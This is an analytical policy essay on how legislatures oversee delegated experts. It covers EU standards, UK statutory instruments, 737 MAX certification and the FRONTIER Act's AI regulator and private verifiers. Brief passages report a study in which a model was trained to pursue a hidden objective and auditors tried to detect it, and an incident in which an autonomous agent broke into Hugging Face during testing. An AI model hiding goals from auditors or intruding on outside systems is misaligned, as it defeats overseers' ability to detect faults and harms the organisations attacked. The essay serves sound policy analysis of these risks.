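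For financial rules, three EU supervisors, for banking, insurance and securities markets, draft technical standards and send them to the Commission for adoption. Under the 2010 regulations that set up the supervisors, the Commission should amend a draft only in "very restricted and extraordinary circumstances", because the supervisors know the markets best. If it wants a change, it must return the draft with reasons, and the supervisor has six weeks to respond. The Commission's yearly committee statistics exclude these standards, so anyone who wants an amendment rate must calculate it from the individual letters and replies. A low rate would prove little in any case, since the Commission is legally expected to defer. The correspondence is more informative than the rate because it shows what the Commission questioned and whether the supervisor had a good answer.

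The European Parliament can block these standards, and did so in September 2016. The supervisors had drafted rules for the information sheets that companies give to small investors, and the Commission had adopted them. Parliament rejected the rules by 602 votes to 4 because its members had found a technical fault that both expert bodies had passed. For products that had regularly lost money, the prescribed calculations could show a gain even in the unfavourable scenario.

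Such rejections are rare. The financial standards that Parliament can block are mostly delegated acts, which the Commission uses to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. Blocking one takes an absolute majority in Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, according to LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, which summarises research on why both have been reluctant to do so. The Commission's committee report gives figures only for an older procedure with a similar veto. In 2023 the Commission adopted 57 measures under that procedure, and Parliament blocked one other draft. In 2022 the Commission adopted 68, and neither institution blocked any.

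The absence of an objection to a delegated act is even weaker evidence of scrutiny than a vote would be. When a parliamentary committee recommends no objection, Parliament can accept the recommendation without voting. The minutes in the European Parliament's *Delegated acts (Rule 111(6))* (2021) record this for a change to the rules on medicines. A political group or a minimum number of members had 24 hours to object. The minutes don't show whether any members studied the text, or any changes the Commission made after hearing from members before it adopted the act.

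In April 2024, Members of Parliament objected to the Commission's plan to define a food ingredient as a nanomaterial if at least 50% of its particles were tiny. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, they objected because the European Food Safety Authority had recommended considering a lower threshold for food, such as 10%, given uncertainty about safety. Members could object without measuring any particles because a second expert body had put a different number on record. Disputes about money can also lead to a veto. Parltrack records that Parliament voted 368 to 297 to reject rules on when applicants lose access to fisheries subsidies.

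### The House of Commons

British ministers write much detailed law as statutory instruments, which Parliament can accept or reject but, with few exceptions, cannot amend. *The Legislative Process*, a 2018 report by the Lords Constitution Committee, cites a count by the Hansard Society, a research charity, which found that Parliament had rejected 16 of more than 169,000 instruments since 1950, 11 of them in the Commons. The 169,000 includes many instruments that never came before either House. Before 2015, ministers were making 3,000 to 3,500 instruments a year, of which about 1,200 were open to parliamentary scrutiny. If the share was similar in earlier decades, the Commons rejected fewer than one in 5,000 of the instruments it could have rejected.

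Some rejections had little to do with scrutiny. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of debates, lists 17 instruments and similar documents that failed in the Commons between 1953 and 1996. In six cases, the government moved the motion against its own measure. One order failed in 1956 because its supporters had no teller, the member who counts a side's votes.

The low rate also reflects how seldom members of Parliament (MPs) get to vote. About three-quarters of the instruments laid before Parliament become law unless either House annuls them within 40 days. The government controls the Commons timetable and does not have to schedule a debate. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, counted more than 800 such instruments in the session from 2019 to 2021. MPs asked to debate 13 and got to debate eight, five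 of them after the 40 days.

The Lords committee concluded that, without a real risk of defeat or any chance to amend, Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping". Britain has unusually good evidence for testing this, because the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments checks almost every general instrument. It considers whether ministers had the power to make the instrument and whether the drafting is sound, but not whether the policy is wise. In its April 2026 report, *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, the committee said it had examined 1,324 instruments during the session and drawn Parliament's attention to 138. About 9% of those examined had a possible legal or drafting fault, not counting those that only needed explaining. A legislature that rejects almost nothing must be approving some of these.

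But only one of the 138 was a draft that needed Parliament's approval before a minister could sign it. Departments routinely send such drafts to the committee's lawyers before submitting them to Parliament, and the lawyers' comments give officials a chance to fix them. The count of rejections leaves out those corrections, so it understates Parliament's influence over the legal quality of these instruments.

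Similar influence over policy is harder to find. Ministers can withdraw a draft and submit a better one, but the Hansard Society's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard* recorded only seven withdrawals among 459 instruments in part of the session that began in November 2023. Ministers resubmitted six of the seven. The Lords can also pass a motion regretting an instrument, but the motion has no legal effect. Lord Thomas of Gresford told the House in October 2024 that peers had passed nine such motions in the previous two sessions, mostly because ministers had not consulted people or had ignored outside information. All nine sets of regulations became law without amendment, according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill* (2024). The Lords committee's description therefore seems fair on policy.

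### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

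Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, during certification. In a June 2020 report, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

In its own investigation, published in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The company did not give the FAA the simulator result.

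The FAA therefore approved an aircraft with the kind of fault it was there to catch. Its officials had not been shown the fault, but the FAA was partly responsible for that. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system, so even a diligent official would have had to piece it together from separate documents. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the checking on the FAA's behalf.

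Deference is justified only if the evidence of reliability concerns the question being decided. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA could have defended its trust in Boeing by pointing to the company's decades of building airliners and the good safety record of earlier 737s. That was evidence that Boeing was reliable in general, but not that its analysis of a new and recently altered system was right.

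Some of the FAA's later decisions raise a different problem, because its staff did have the relevant information. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, who wanted better protection for the rudder cables if an engine broke apart. The specialists had put their objections in writing, so investigators could find them later. The FAA and Boeing maintained that the certification had followed the rules.

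### What an outsider can look for

Congress should be able to find out whether anyone is checking an AI regulator's experts without waiting for a crash. Several signs can help, though outsiders can currently see only some of them at the bodies that test AI models.

One sign of justified deference is a recorded reason that is specific enough to be wrong. "We reviewed the evidence and agree" could accompany any decision. A long explanation isn't necessarily specific either, as the EPA's 200-page preamble on air quality suggests. METR comes closest to meeting this standard, because it publishes its arguments about Anthropic's risk reports and identifies conclusions that rest on private evidence. The US government's testing centre no longer publishes assessments of individual models, and the federal scheme for covered frontier models does not require anyone to publish a result.

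Successive drafts show changes made before a vote, which the rejection rates above all leave out. If a regulator proposes a threshold, receives a good objection and changes the number, a reader can see that the review had an effect. At present this is possible mainly for guidance. When NIST finishes its guide to measuring how much a model helps its users, readers can compare the final version with the draft. They cannot do the same for a test of a particular model if the testers release only a finished report.

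Approvers can use written dissent to see which findings deserve a second look. An FDA panel publishes its vote, so anyone can see that it backed the drug volanesorsen by only 12 to 8 in 2018. The FDA never approved the drug. More generally, Zhang and colleagues found that disagreements between the FDA and its panels varied with how much the advisers agreed with each other. AI testers usually publish a single joint conclusion, so a legislator who reads that a model is below a danger threshold cannot tell whether the whole team thought so or a third of it objected. Adding the number who disagreed and their main reason would take almost no effort and would rarely help an attacker.

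Planting errors is the most direct test, because whoever plants them knows they are there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had access to neither the model's internal workings nor its training data, failed. The experiment shows that researchers can measure how well AI testers detect a fault, and that testers' success depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. But the teams knew that something was wrong, and people doing a routine review under a deadline would probably find less. No US federal law requires official testers to take such a test or publish their score. Congress could also have the people who approve the testers' work tested, by mixing a few deliberately flawed reports in with the real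 ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they send back.

Finally, outsiders can check whether decisions change when the evidence does. Between 2010 and 2021, FDA panels voted twice on each of eight new drugs. They opposed six of them the first time and supported all eight the second time, after which the FDA approved them all. The panels' advice seems to have mattered, though a critic would want to know what changed between the votes. For AI, outsiders would need to compare test results with release decisions across enough models to show a pattern, and the public record is still too thin for that. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, it probably wasn't rubber-stamping its own centre's tests, since it seems to have largely ignored those tests. Anthropic does seem to have responded to evidence when it delayed new models in November because its filters were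 not good enough, but the company was judging its own work. Under the federal scheme, outsiders may not know that a review took place.

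## What AI laws and bills hand over

Legislators who write an AI law must decide which questions to settle in its text and which to leave to someone else. Numbers in a statute go out of date, but an agency with the power to change them may have aims legislators do not share. The FRONTIER Act has both problems, because it would give one official wide powers over developers' safety plans but would not let that official lower the number that determines which models the law covers.

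### The standard trade-off

Political scientists usually model this choice with only two quantities. On the line of AI rules used earlier, the legislature wants 0 and higher numbers are stricter. When members vote, they cannot foresee everything that will affect how strict a rule turns out to be. For instance, if developers learn to train models with fewer computing operations, a threshold set in operations will miss some dangerous models, and the law will be laxer than members intended. Political scientists treat such unforeseen effects as a random shift that averages zero and has variance s². If members fix the rule in the statute, their best choice is to aim at 0, and the outcome misses by the size of the shift. If their loss is the square of the miss, it averages s².

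An agency acts later, when its staff know the shift and can cancel it. But they aim for the agency's own goal, which is a distance d from the legislature's, so the outcome always misses the legislature's goal by d, and the loss is d². Delegation is better when d² is less than s².

Suppose s is 3, so a rule fixed in the statute gives members an average loss of 9. If the agency's d is 2, delegating gives them a loss of 4, so they should delegate. If its d is 4, the loss from delegating rises to 16, and they should write the rule themselves, even though they know it will probably turn out wrong.

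Members can also delegate within limits. Suppose the shift is equally likely to make a rule 3 too strict or 3 too lax, and the statute bars the agency from writing any rule stricter than 3.

| Average loss to the legislature | Agency wants 2 | Agency wants 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature fixes the rule at 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Agency decides freely | 4 | 16 |
| Agency decides, but can write nothing stricter than 3 | 2 | 8 |

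When the shift makes rules 3 too lax, an agency whose goal is 4 stricter than the legislature's would write a rule of 7 if it could. The limit holds it to 3, which cancels the shift and gives the legislature exactly what it wanted. With the limit in place, even this agency is slightly better for members than a fixed rule. But this limit only helps against an agency that is stricter than the legislature. An agency whose goal was 4 laxer would never reach the limit, and the loss would stay at 16.

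The model also assumes that the agency learns what the legislature could not foresee. Members who delegate without paying for expertise get most of the disadvantages of delegation and few of the benefits. For example, if a badly funded agency with d = 2 removes only half the variance, the loss is 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, only slightly less than the 9 from a fixed rule.

### Delegation under divided government

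David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran tested a fuller version of this model in *Delegating Powers* (1999). In each of 257 important laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1992, they counted the provisions that let the executive branch decide something and the limits attached, such as deadlines, reporting duties and rights of appeal. Congress delegated more on complicated subjects, which raise s in the model. It gave the executive less discretion when the President came from the other party, which raises d. When it did delegate under divided government, it tended to prefer independent commissions to departments run by the President's cabinet.

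Political conflict and uncertainty about the subject will both be high in 2027. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), President Trump has bristled at anything that could hold the industry back and has encouraged companies to police themselves, while Democrats want binding rules. Frontier AI is also among the hardest subjects to predict. We can't tell from Epstein and O'Halloran's model alone whether conflict or uncertainty will affect delegation more, but their results suggest that Democrats will try to write more of the law themselves and attach more conditions to whatever they delegate.

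Earlier Congresses gave powers to commissions to keep them away from the President. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, choosing a commission over the Commerce Department would do much less to achieve this. That leaves Congress with bodies that the President does not control, mainly courts and the states.

The 257 laws are an imperfect guide to 2027. They include only bills that passed, not those that divided government blocked, and blocking bills may be its likelier effect next year. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. With at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Without those votes, they can pass only a law that Trump is willing to sign, and he has little reason to sign one that limits his own officials' discretion. A statute would also outlast his administration, so members who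 write tight limits because they distrust it would impose the same limits on the next one, whose aims may be closer to theirs.

### The FRONTIER Act's progress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take over in January, it dies and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

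Trahan seems to be preparing for that. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline of a revised bill, but not its full text. The revised version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, instead of barring all new state duties on developers over catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

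A Congress that expects to disagree with the regulator has good reason to keep stricter state laws, because California can still enforce strong rules if the federal office writes weak ones. Keeping those laws also weakens the regulator, as Oregon's safety net weakened school boards. However, none of these changes would alter how the Under Secretary is chosen or let the office lower the coverage threshold.

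### One official's rules

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives nearly all its rulemaking power to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, including the power to write the three sets of rules due within 180 days.

One set lays down minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The bill lists topics that each framework must cover, including how the developer picks its risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects the model from theft, but it doesn't set the thresholds. Under the phrase "minimum requirements", the Under Secretary could accept any threshold that the developer explains, or could require particular ones. That choice would largely determine whether the bill works as a transparency law or a safety standard.

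Another set of rules governs the licensing of private verifiers. The last defines which changes to a model or a framework are big enough to matter. A developer that makes a "substantial modification" to a model must publish a new report on the model's risks. The bill defines the term as a significant change in deployment, such as a new feature, that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary, but it does not say when an assessment is necessary. Companies change their models often, so the rule that fills this gap will determine how many of those changes the public hears about.

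The list of subjects is fairly short, and Rep. Trahan's office describes the authority as "narrow." But the bill gives the Under Secretary wide discretion within each subject, and also allows any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the system of verifiers.

The deadlines look hard to meet. Each rule must go through public notice and comment. If the office allows 60 days for comments, it has 120 days left to hire its staff, write three drafts, answer the objections and publish the results. The bill authorises no money for this, and the office can charge fees only to cover the cost of a register of large developers. The sponsors' June discussion draft would have put CAISI in charge and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In the model's terms, the sponsors have kept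 the delegation but dropped much of what would have made it worthwhile, although Congress could still provide money in a separate law.

Large developers must publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, even if the Under Secretary misses a deadline for the rules. If the rules come late, the companies will write their first frameworks by their own standards, and the office will then be asking them to change systems they have already built.

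#### An appointment without the Senate

The bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The department's other Under Secretaries need the Senate's approval. The Constitution allows Congress to let a department head appoint lower-ranking officers, and an official who reports to the Secretary would probably qualify. The drafters may not have intended this difference. The June draft gave much of this work to CAISI's director, whom the Secretary would also have appointed, and they may have kept that arrangement when they gave the work to an Under Secretary instead.

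Whether or not it was an accident, skipping confirmation would take a good deal of control from the Senate. At a confirmation hearing, senators could ask a nominee how strict the minimum requirements will be and whether the threshold should rise, and they could reject someone whose answers they disliked. This is one of the few ways Congress still has to choose a regulator whose aims are close to its own. Democrats will have 56 senators from January, more than enough to reject a nominee. The best argument for leaving it out is speed, since confirmation can take months and the Under Secretary has only 180 days to write the rules. The drafters could deal with that by starting the 180 days when the Under Secretary takes office.

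### What counts as acceptable

The FRONTIER Act does try to answer the most important policy question itself, which is how much catastrophic risk to accept. Verifiers must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and it involves certain weapons, crimes by a model acting without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

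Suppose two models are equally dangerous, each with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, an expected loss of $2 billion. If the first brings $10 billion of benefits and the second $1 billion, only the first passes a test that weighs benefits against expected harm. Such a test is reasonable, because a model that speeds up the search for new medicines may well justify a risk that a toy does not. But the most capable models will usually promise the largest benefits, so the test allows the most risk where a mistake would probably be hardest to contain.

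The test also compares totals. Suppose the developer of the $10 billion model could halve the chance of disaster with a safeguard that costs $20 million. The safeguard would save $1 billion in expected harm, fifty times its cost, but the model passes without it. The model would fail if the definition required each further safeguard that was worth its cost. The Under Secretary might be able to demand such safeguards through the rules on frameworks, but a developer could argue in court that Congress had defined "acceptable" and that its model already met the definition.

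The bill also doesn't specify how to value a death, whether a developer's profits count as a benefit, or how to treat people who bear the risk without using the model. Whoever applies the test has to settle these questions and supply a probability that nobody can yet estimate well. Congress has therefore chosen a method for making the policy judgement but left most of the judgement to others. It could keep more of it by adding a ceiling, such as a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe that applies however large the benefits are.

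### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best includes models that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. It requires a review at least every two years.

These instructions conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. The bill would cover a model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today. If developers need half as many operations each year to reach the same ability, an equally capable model will need 6 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3 × 10²⁵ after two, when the first review is due. To keep covering such models, the threshold would have to fall to about 2.5 × 10²⁵. An Under Secretary who followed the bill's criteria would find the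 threshold four times too high, but could only announce that no increase was warranted.

The problem already exists, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan disclosed in December. His figure and the bill both count reinforcement learning, so they are comparable.

As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the drafters may have wanted to be able to spare them. But the bill already reserves its heavier duties for companies above certain levels of revenue and spending, and training a model for less money doesn't make it less dangerous.

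Letting the threshold rise but not fall is a limit of the kind in the model, and it protects against officials who want to regulate more companies than Congress intended. A Democratic Congress dealing with Trump's appointee would worry instead that the appointee wanted to regulate fewer. Under the bill as drafted, the appointee could raise the threshold to 10²⁷, and members who objected would need a new statute to lower it. The office would have to justify the change under the bill's criteria, and a court could reject a weak justification, but court review is slower and less certain than withholding the power to raise the threshold.

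Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far but wants the Under Secretary to be able to both raise and lower the threshold. He would also let the Commerce Department choose benchmarks and cover any model that scored high enough on one of them. This would catch efficient models directly, but it would give officials much more power than adjusting a number does, because they would decide which dangers to measure and what score counts as dangerous. Congress could instead write a range into the statute, for example from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, and let the Under Secretary move the threshold within it. The office could then respond to new facts, while any larger change would still need a vote in Congress.

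King points out another gap. To count as "very large", and so need a licensed verifier, a developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would not qualify. It would not even be "large", which also requires revenue of more than $50 million. The Under Secretary could not fix this either, because these amounts, too, can only go up.

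### Who can change the definition elsewhere

California and the European Union also define the models they regulate by training operations, but they divide the power to change the number differently.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | California's S.B. 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ |
| Who proposes a change | Under Secretary | Department of Technology | Commission |
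| Who decides | Under Secretary | Legislature, by a new law | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Can the number fall? | No | Yes | Yes |

S.B. 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must take account of federal and international thresholds, and should prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can check. Kaplan's disclosure gives the department an obvious question to start with, and its first recommendations are due less than a month after that disclosure, by 1 January 2027.

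Legislators in Sacramento keep the decision, and the yearly report gives them facts they would otherwise lack. The weakness is that the threshold doesn't change unless they act. If the department recommends 3 × 10²⁵ and the legislature is busy, the threshold stays at 10²⁶, and companies that benefit from the old number can keep it by delaying a bill. A federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, takes a similar approach. According to a summary from her office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would recommend updates to the bill's frontier AI section every year. This version is weaker because the adviser works for the President, not for Congress.

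In the EU, by contrast, a change to the threshold takes effect if legislators do nothing. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission make such changes by delegated act when better algorithms or hardware make them necessary. Either Parliament or the Council can block a change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They rarely object, so the Commission holds most of the real authority. Its power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

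The European threshold is also less decisive. The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, but the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable, so it could deal with an unusually efficient model without changing the number. This makes the EU's threshold much harder to outgrow than the FRONTIER Act's. It also means that the European Parliament has let the Commission decide, case by case, which companies have the heaviest duties.

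The reach of a threshold set in dollars changes with the price of computing. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as many operations before reaching $100 million. If prices kept falling, the law would cover fewer models of a given size each year, even though no one had decided to narrow it.

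Lieu and Moran's bill also shows how members can make mistakes when they write the details themselves. The two introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in began during an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's account implies that the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. An agency with power to define "incident" could correct such a mistake by rule, while Congress would need to pass another law.

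### Giving the decision to a judge, or keeping it

Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to halt a model to a judge rather than an agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order that a court would review later. Anthropic's preference is understandable given what happened to its products in June.

Congress might like the idea because a President cannot dismiss a federal judge, so a judge's decisions are less likely to follow the White House's wishes. In the model, moving the decision to a court may reduce d, but it probably leaves more of s in place, because a judge knows less about frontier models than almost any regulator would. The judge would have to rely on what each side presented, so officials would need their own strong testing staff, as Weinberg thought reactor hearings did. Congress would still have to tell the judge how much risk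 justifies a halt. If the statute specifies only "unreasonable" or "imminent" risk, a judge will make the policy judgement instead of a cabinet secretary.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress itself to decide which AI to ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far beyond human ability, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The idea of a ban has some support in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

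Whether or not it is good policy, a ban on superintelligence openly settles how much risk is acceptable, a question most AI bills leave to officials. Legislators who vote for it have decided that no benefit from superintelligence is worth the danger, and voters can hold them to that. A regulator would have much less room to substitute its own view.

The technical judgements remain, and some could have large consequences. Someone has to decide whether a particular system has one of the precursor traits. The magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If that is right, members would be banning products that hundreds of millions of people use, perhaps without meaning to, and whoever interpreted the list of traits would in practice decide which products stayed legal. A ban on AI that builds better AI would also be hard to interpret, because models already write most of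 the code at leading companies and there is no sharp line between helping with research and doing it. In the model, Congress has removed d and accepted all of s. That is a reasonable choice for members who think no regulator would share their aims, as long as they expect to keep amending the definitions.

### Saying what is delegated

Most of the problems in these bills are hard to see without reading them line by line. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) proposes that every grant of rulemaking power should state, in a standard form, who may act, what they may regulate, the deadline for acting and how long the power lasts. Its template names the official and the subjects, sets a deadline of 18 months and ends the power after 10 years unless Congress renews it. The committee would also publish an inventory of every rule it believes a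 bill authorises.

*Loper Bright* gave Congress a reason to adopt such a form, because an express delegation is now safer in court than a vague one. Two years after the ruling, no chamber, committee or drafting office in Congress had changed how it writes delegations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

Montana already requires each delegation to spell out what an agency's rules may and may not contain. EU laws must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of every power to adopt delegated acts. Since 2016 their drafters have used standard clauses, which make it easy to keep a public register of each power and each act adopted under it. The European Parliament's committees pressed for about 20 years to get this far. The new committee chairs in Congress could start in January, because a committee can adopt such a practice for its own bills without a statute or the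 President's signature.

The FRONTIER Act would do fairly well on the first three questions. It names the official, lists the main subjects and sets deadlines, though these are much tighter than the template's. An inventory would still help by drawing attention to the open-ended power to make other "reasonably necessary" rules for the verifiers, which leaves unclear what the official may regulate. It would also put the entry "may raise the threshold, may not lower it" next to the instruction to consider better algorithms, and a member's aide might notice the conflict. Someone checking the references might also notice that the clause on thresholds points to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions have numbers, not letters. A judge would probably work out that this means the twelfth definition, but the drafting is careless for a limit on a power that companies are likely to fight over.

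The FRONTIER Act has no end date for its transparency and auditing duties or for its limits on the states. The June draft would have ended both after three years unless Congress renewed them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that the limits on state law would be permanent and would begin immediately, although the market of private verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for licensing any verifiers. While the verifier market develops, states could not add new duties and the federal substitute would not yet exist.

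Deciding how long a power should last is harder than the template suggests. The 2018 Act that Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic's models was eight years old at the time, so a ten-year limit would not have stopped him. A much shorter limit risks leaving an outdated threshold in force if the power to change it expires and a divided Congress cannot agree to renew it. The EU's automatic renewal avoids this risk, but makes it easy for legislators never to look at the power again. For AI, a review date with a report published beforehand may be more useful than letting the rulemaking power expire.

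A larger weakness is that a delegation can be explicit and still hand over the policy judgement. The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk mitigation specifies its subject and its test, but leaves others to decide what a life is worth and whose benefits count. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that clarity depends on how drafters fill in the blanks of its template, but the template does not prompt drafters to identify which blanks involve a choice about risk.

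Maine's legislature has to label every grant of rulemaking power as "routine technical" or "major substantive", and it reviews major substantive rules before they take effect. Under such a system, the format of an incident report could be routine, while the threshold and the minimum requirements for frameworks would be major. Legislators would have to say which decisions they regarded as policy while they could still choose to make those decisions themselves. They might mislabel some, such as the definition of a "substantial modification", which looks routine but probably isn't. Maine's legislature also needs the governor's signature to reject a rule, and Congress would need the President's, so a federal version of the label would do more to warn Congress than to stop a regulator that the President supported.

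## Passing the judgement on to private verifiers and standards bodies

Under the FRONTIER Act, government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) would do much of the technical work and assess whether developers manage their risks adequately. Congress would therefore delegate twice, first to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and then, through that official, to the IVOs.

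Each body in such a chain may have a different goal. In the model of delegation used earlier, suppose the official's goal is 2 points laxer than Congress's and the verifier's is 2 points laxer than the official's. If the official cannot check the verifier's work, the outcome is 4 points from Congress's goal instead of 2. The model squares this distance, so the loss rises from 4 to 16. A verifier that knows more than the agency can offset some of that loss. The badly funded agency in the earlier example removed only half the uncertainty and left Congress with a loss of 8.5. A verifier that removed all of it would do better only if its goal was less than about 0.9 points further from Congress's than the agency's was.

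American courts allow this kind of delegation if a public official keeps the formal authority. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers set terms for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised version, in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court used similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned the Federal Communications Commission's reliance on a private company to estimate how much its phone subsidies will cost. The FCC has the final say, but under its own rules the company's projections take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court accepted this arrangement, so Congress can't count on judges to make sure officials check private work.

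### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

The sponsors' June draft would have made every large frontier developer hire a verifier, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill would require this only of the few "very large" developers. Other large developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, not whether those frameworks are good enough.

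The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires an applicant for a licence to send the Under Secretary a plan. The plan must set out the applicant's benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it will prescribe and check corrections, how its methods will keep up with the technology, its subcontractors, and its testers' qualifications. The Under Secretary, who may consult expert panels, must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Loss of control remains so hard to measure that no applicant could honestly claim its plan ensures this, so the Under Secretary would have to read the phrase loosely or license no one.

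The developer then hires one of the licensed verifiers and must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it before the Under Secretary sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any weaknesses, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on whether the planned fixes are enough.

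A developer can mostly keep running a model that its verifier considers inadequate. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but none for running such a model. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier decides that the risk of catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model even without the Under Secretary's agreement. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps earlier.

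| Who | What they decide | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | That a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | Voters |
| Under Secretary | Whether a verifier's plan is adequate | Secretary of Commerce |
| Verifier | How to measure the risk, and whether the developer has reduced it enough | The developer, from those with a licence |
| Developer | Its own risk thresholds, and what to do about the verifier's advice | Shareholders |
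| Secretary of Commerce | Whether to stop a model in an emergency | The President, with the Senate's consent |

Outside an emergency, the verifier judges what risk is acceptable and the developer decides whether to act on that judgement.

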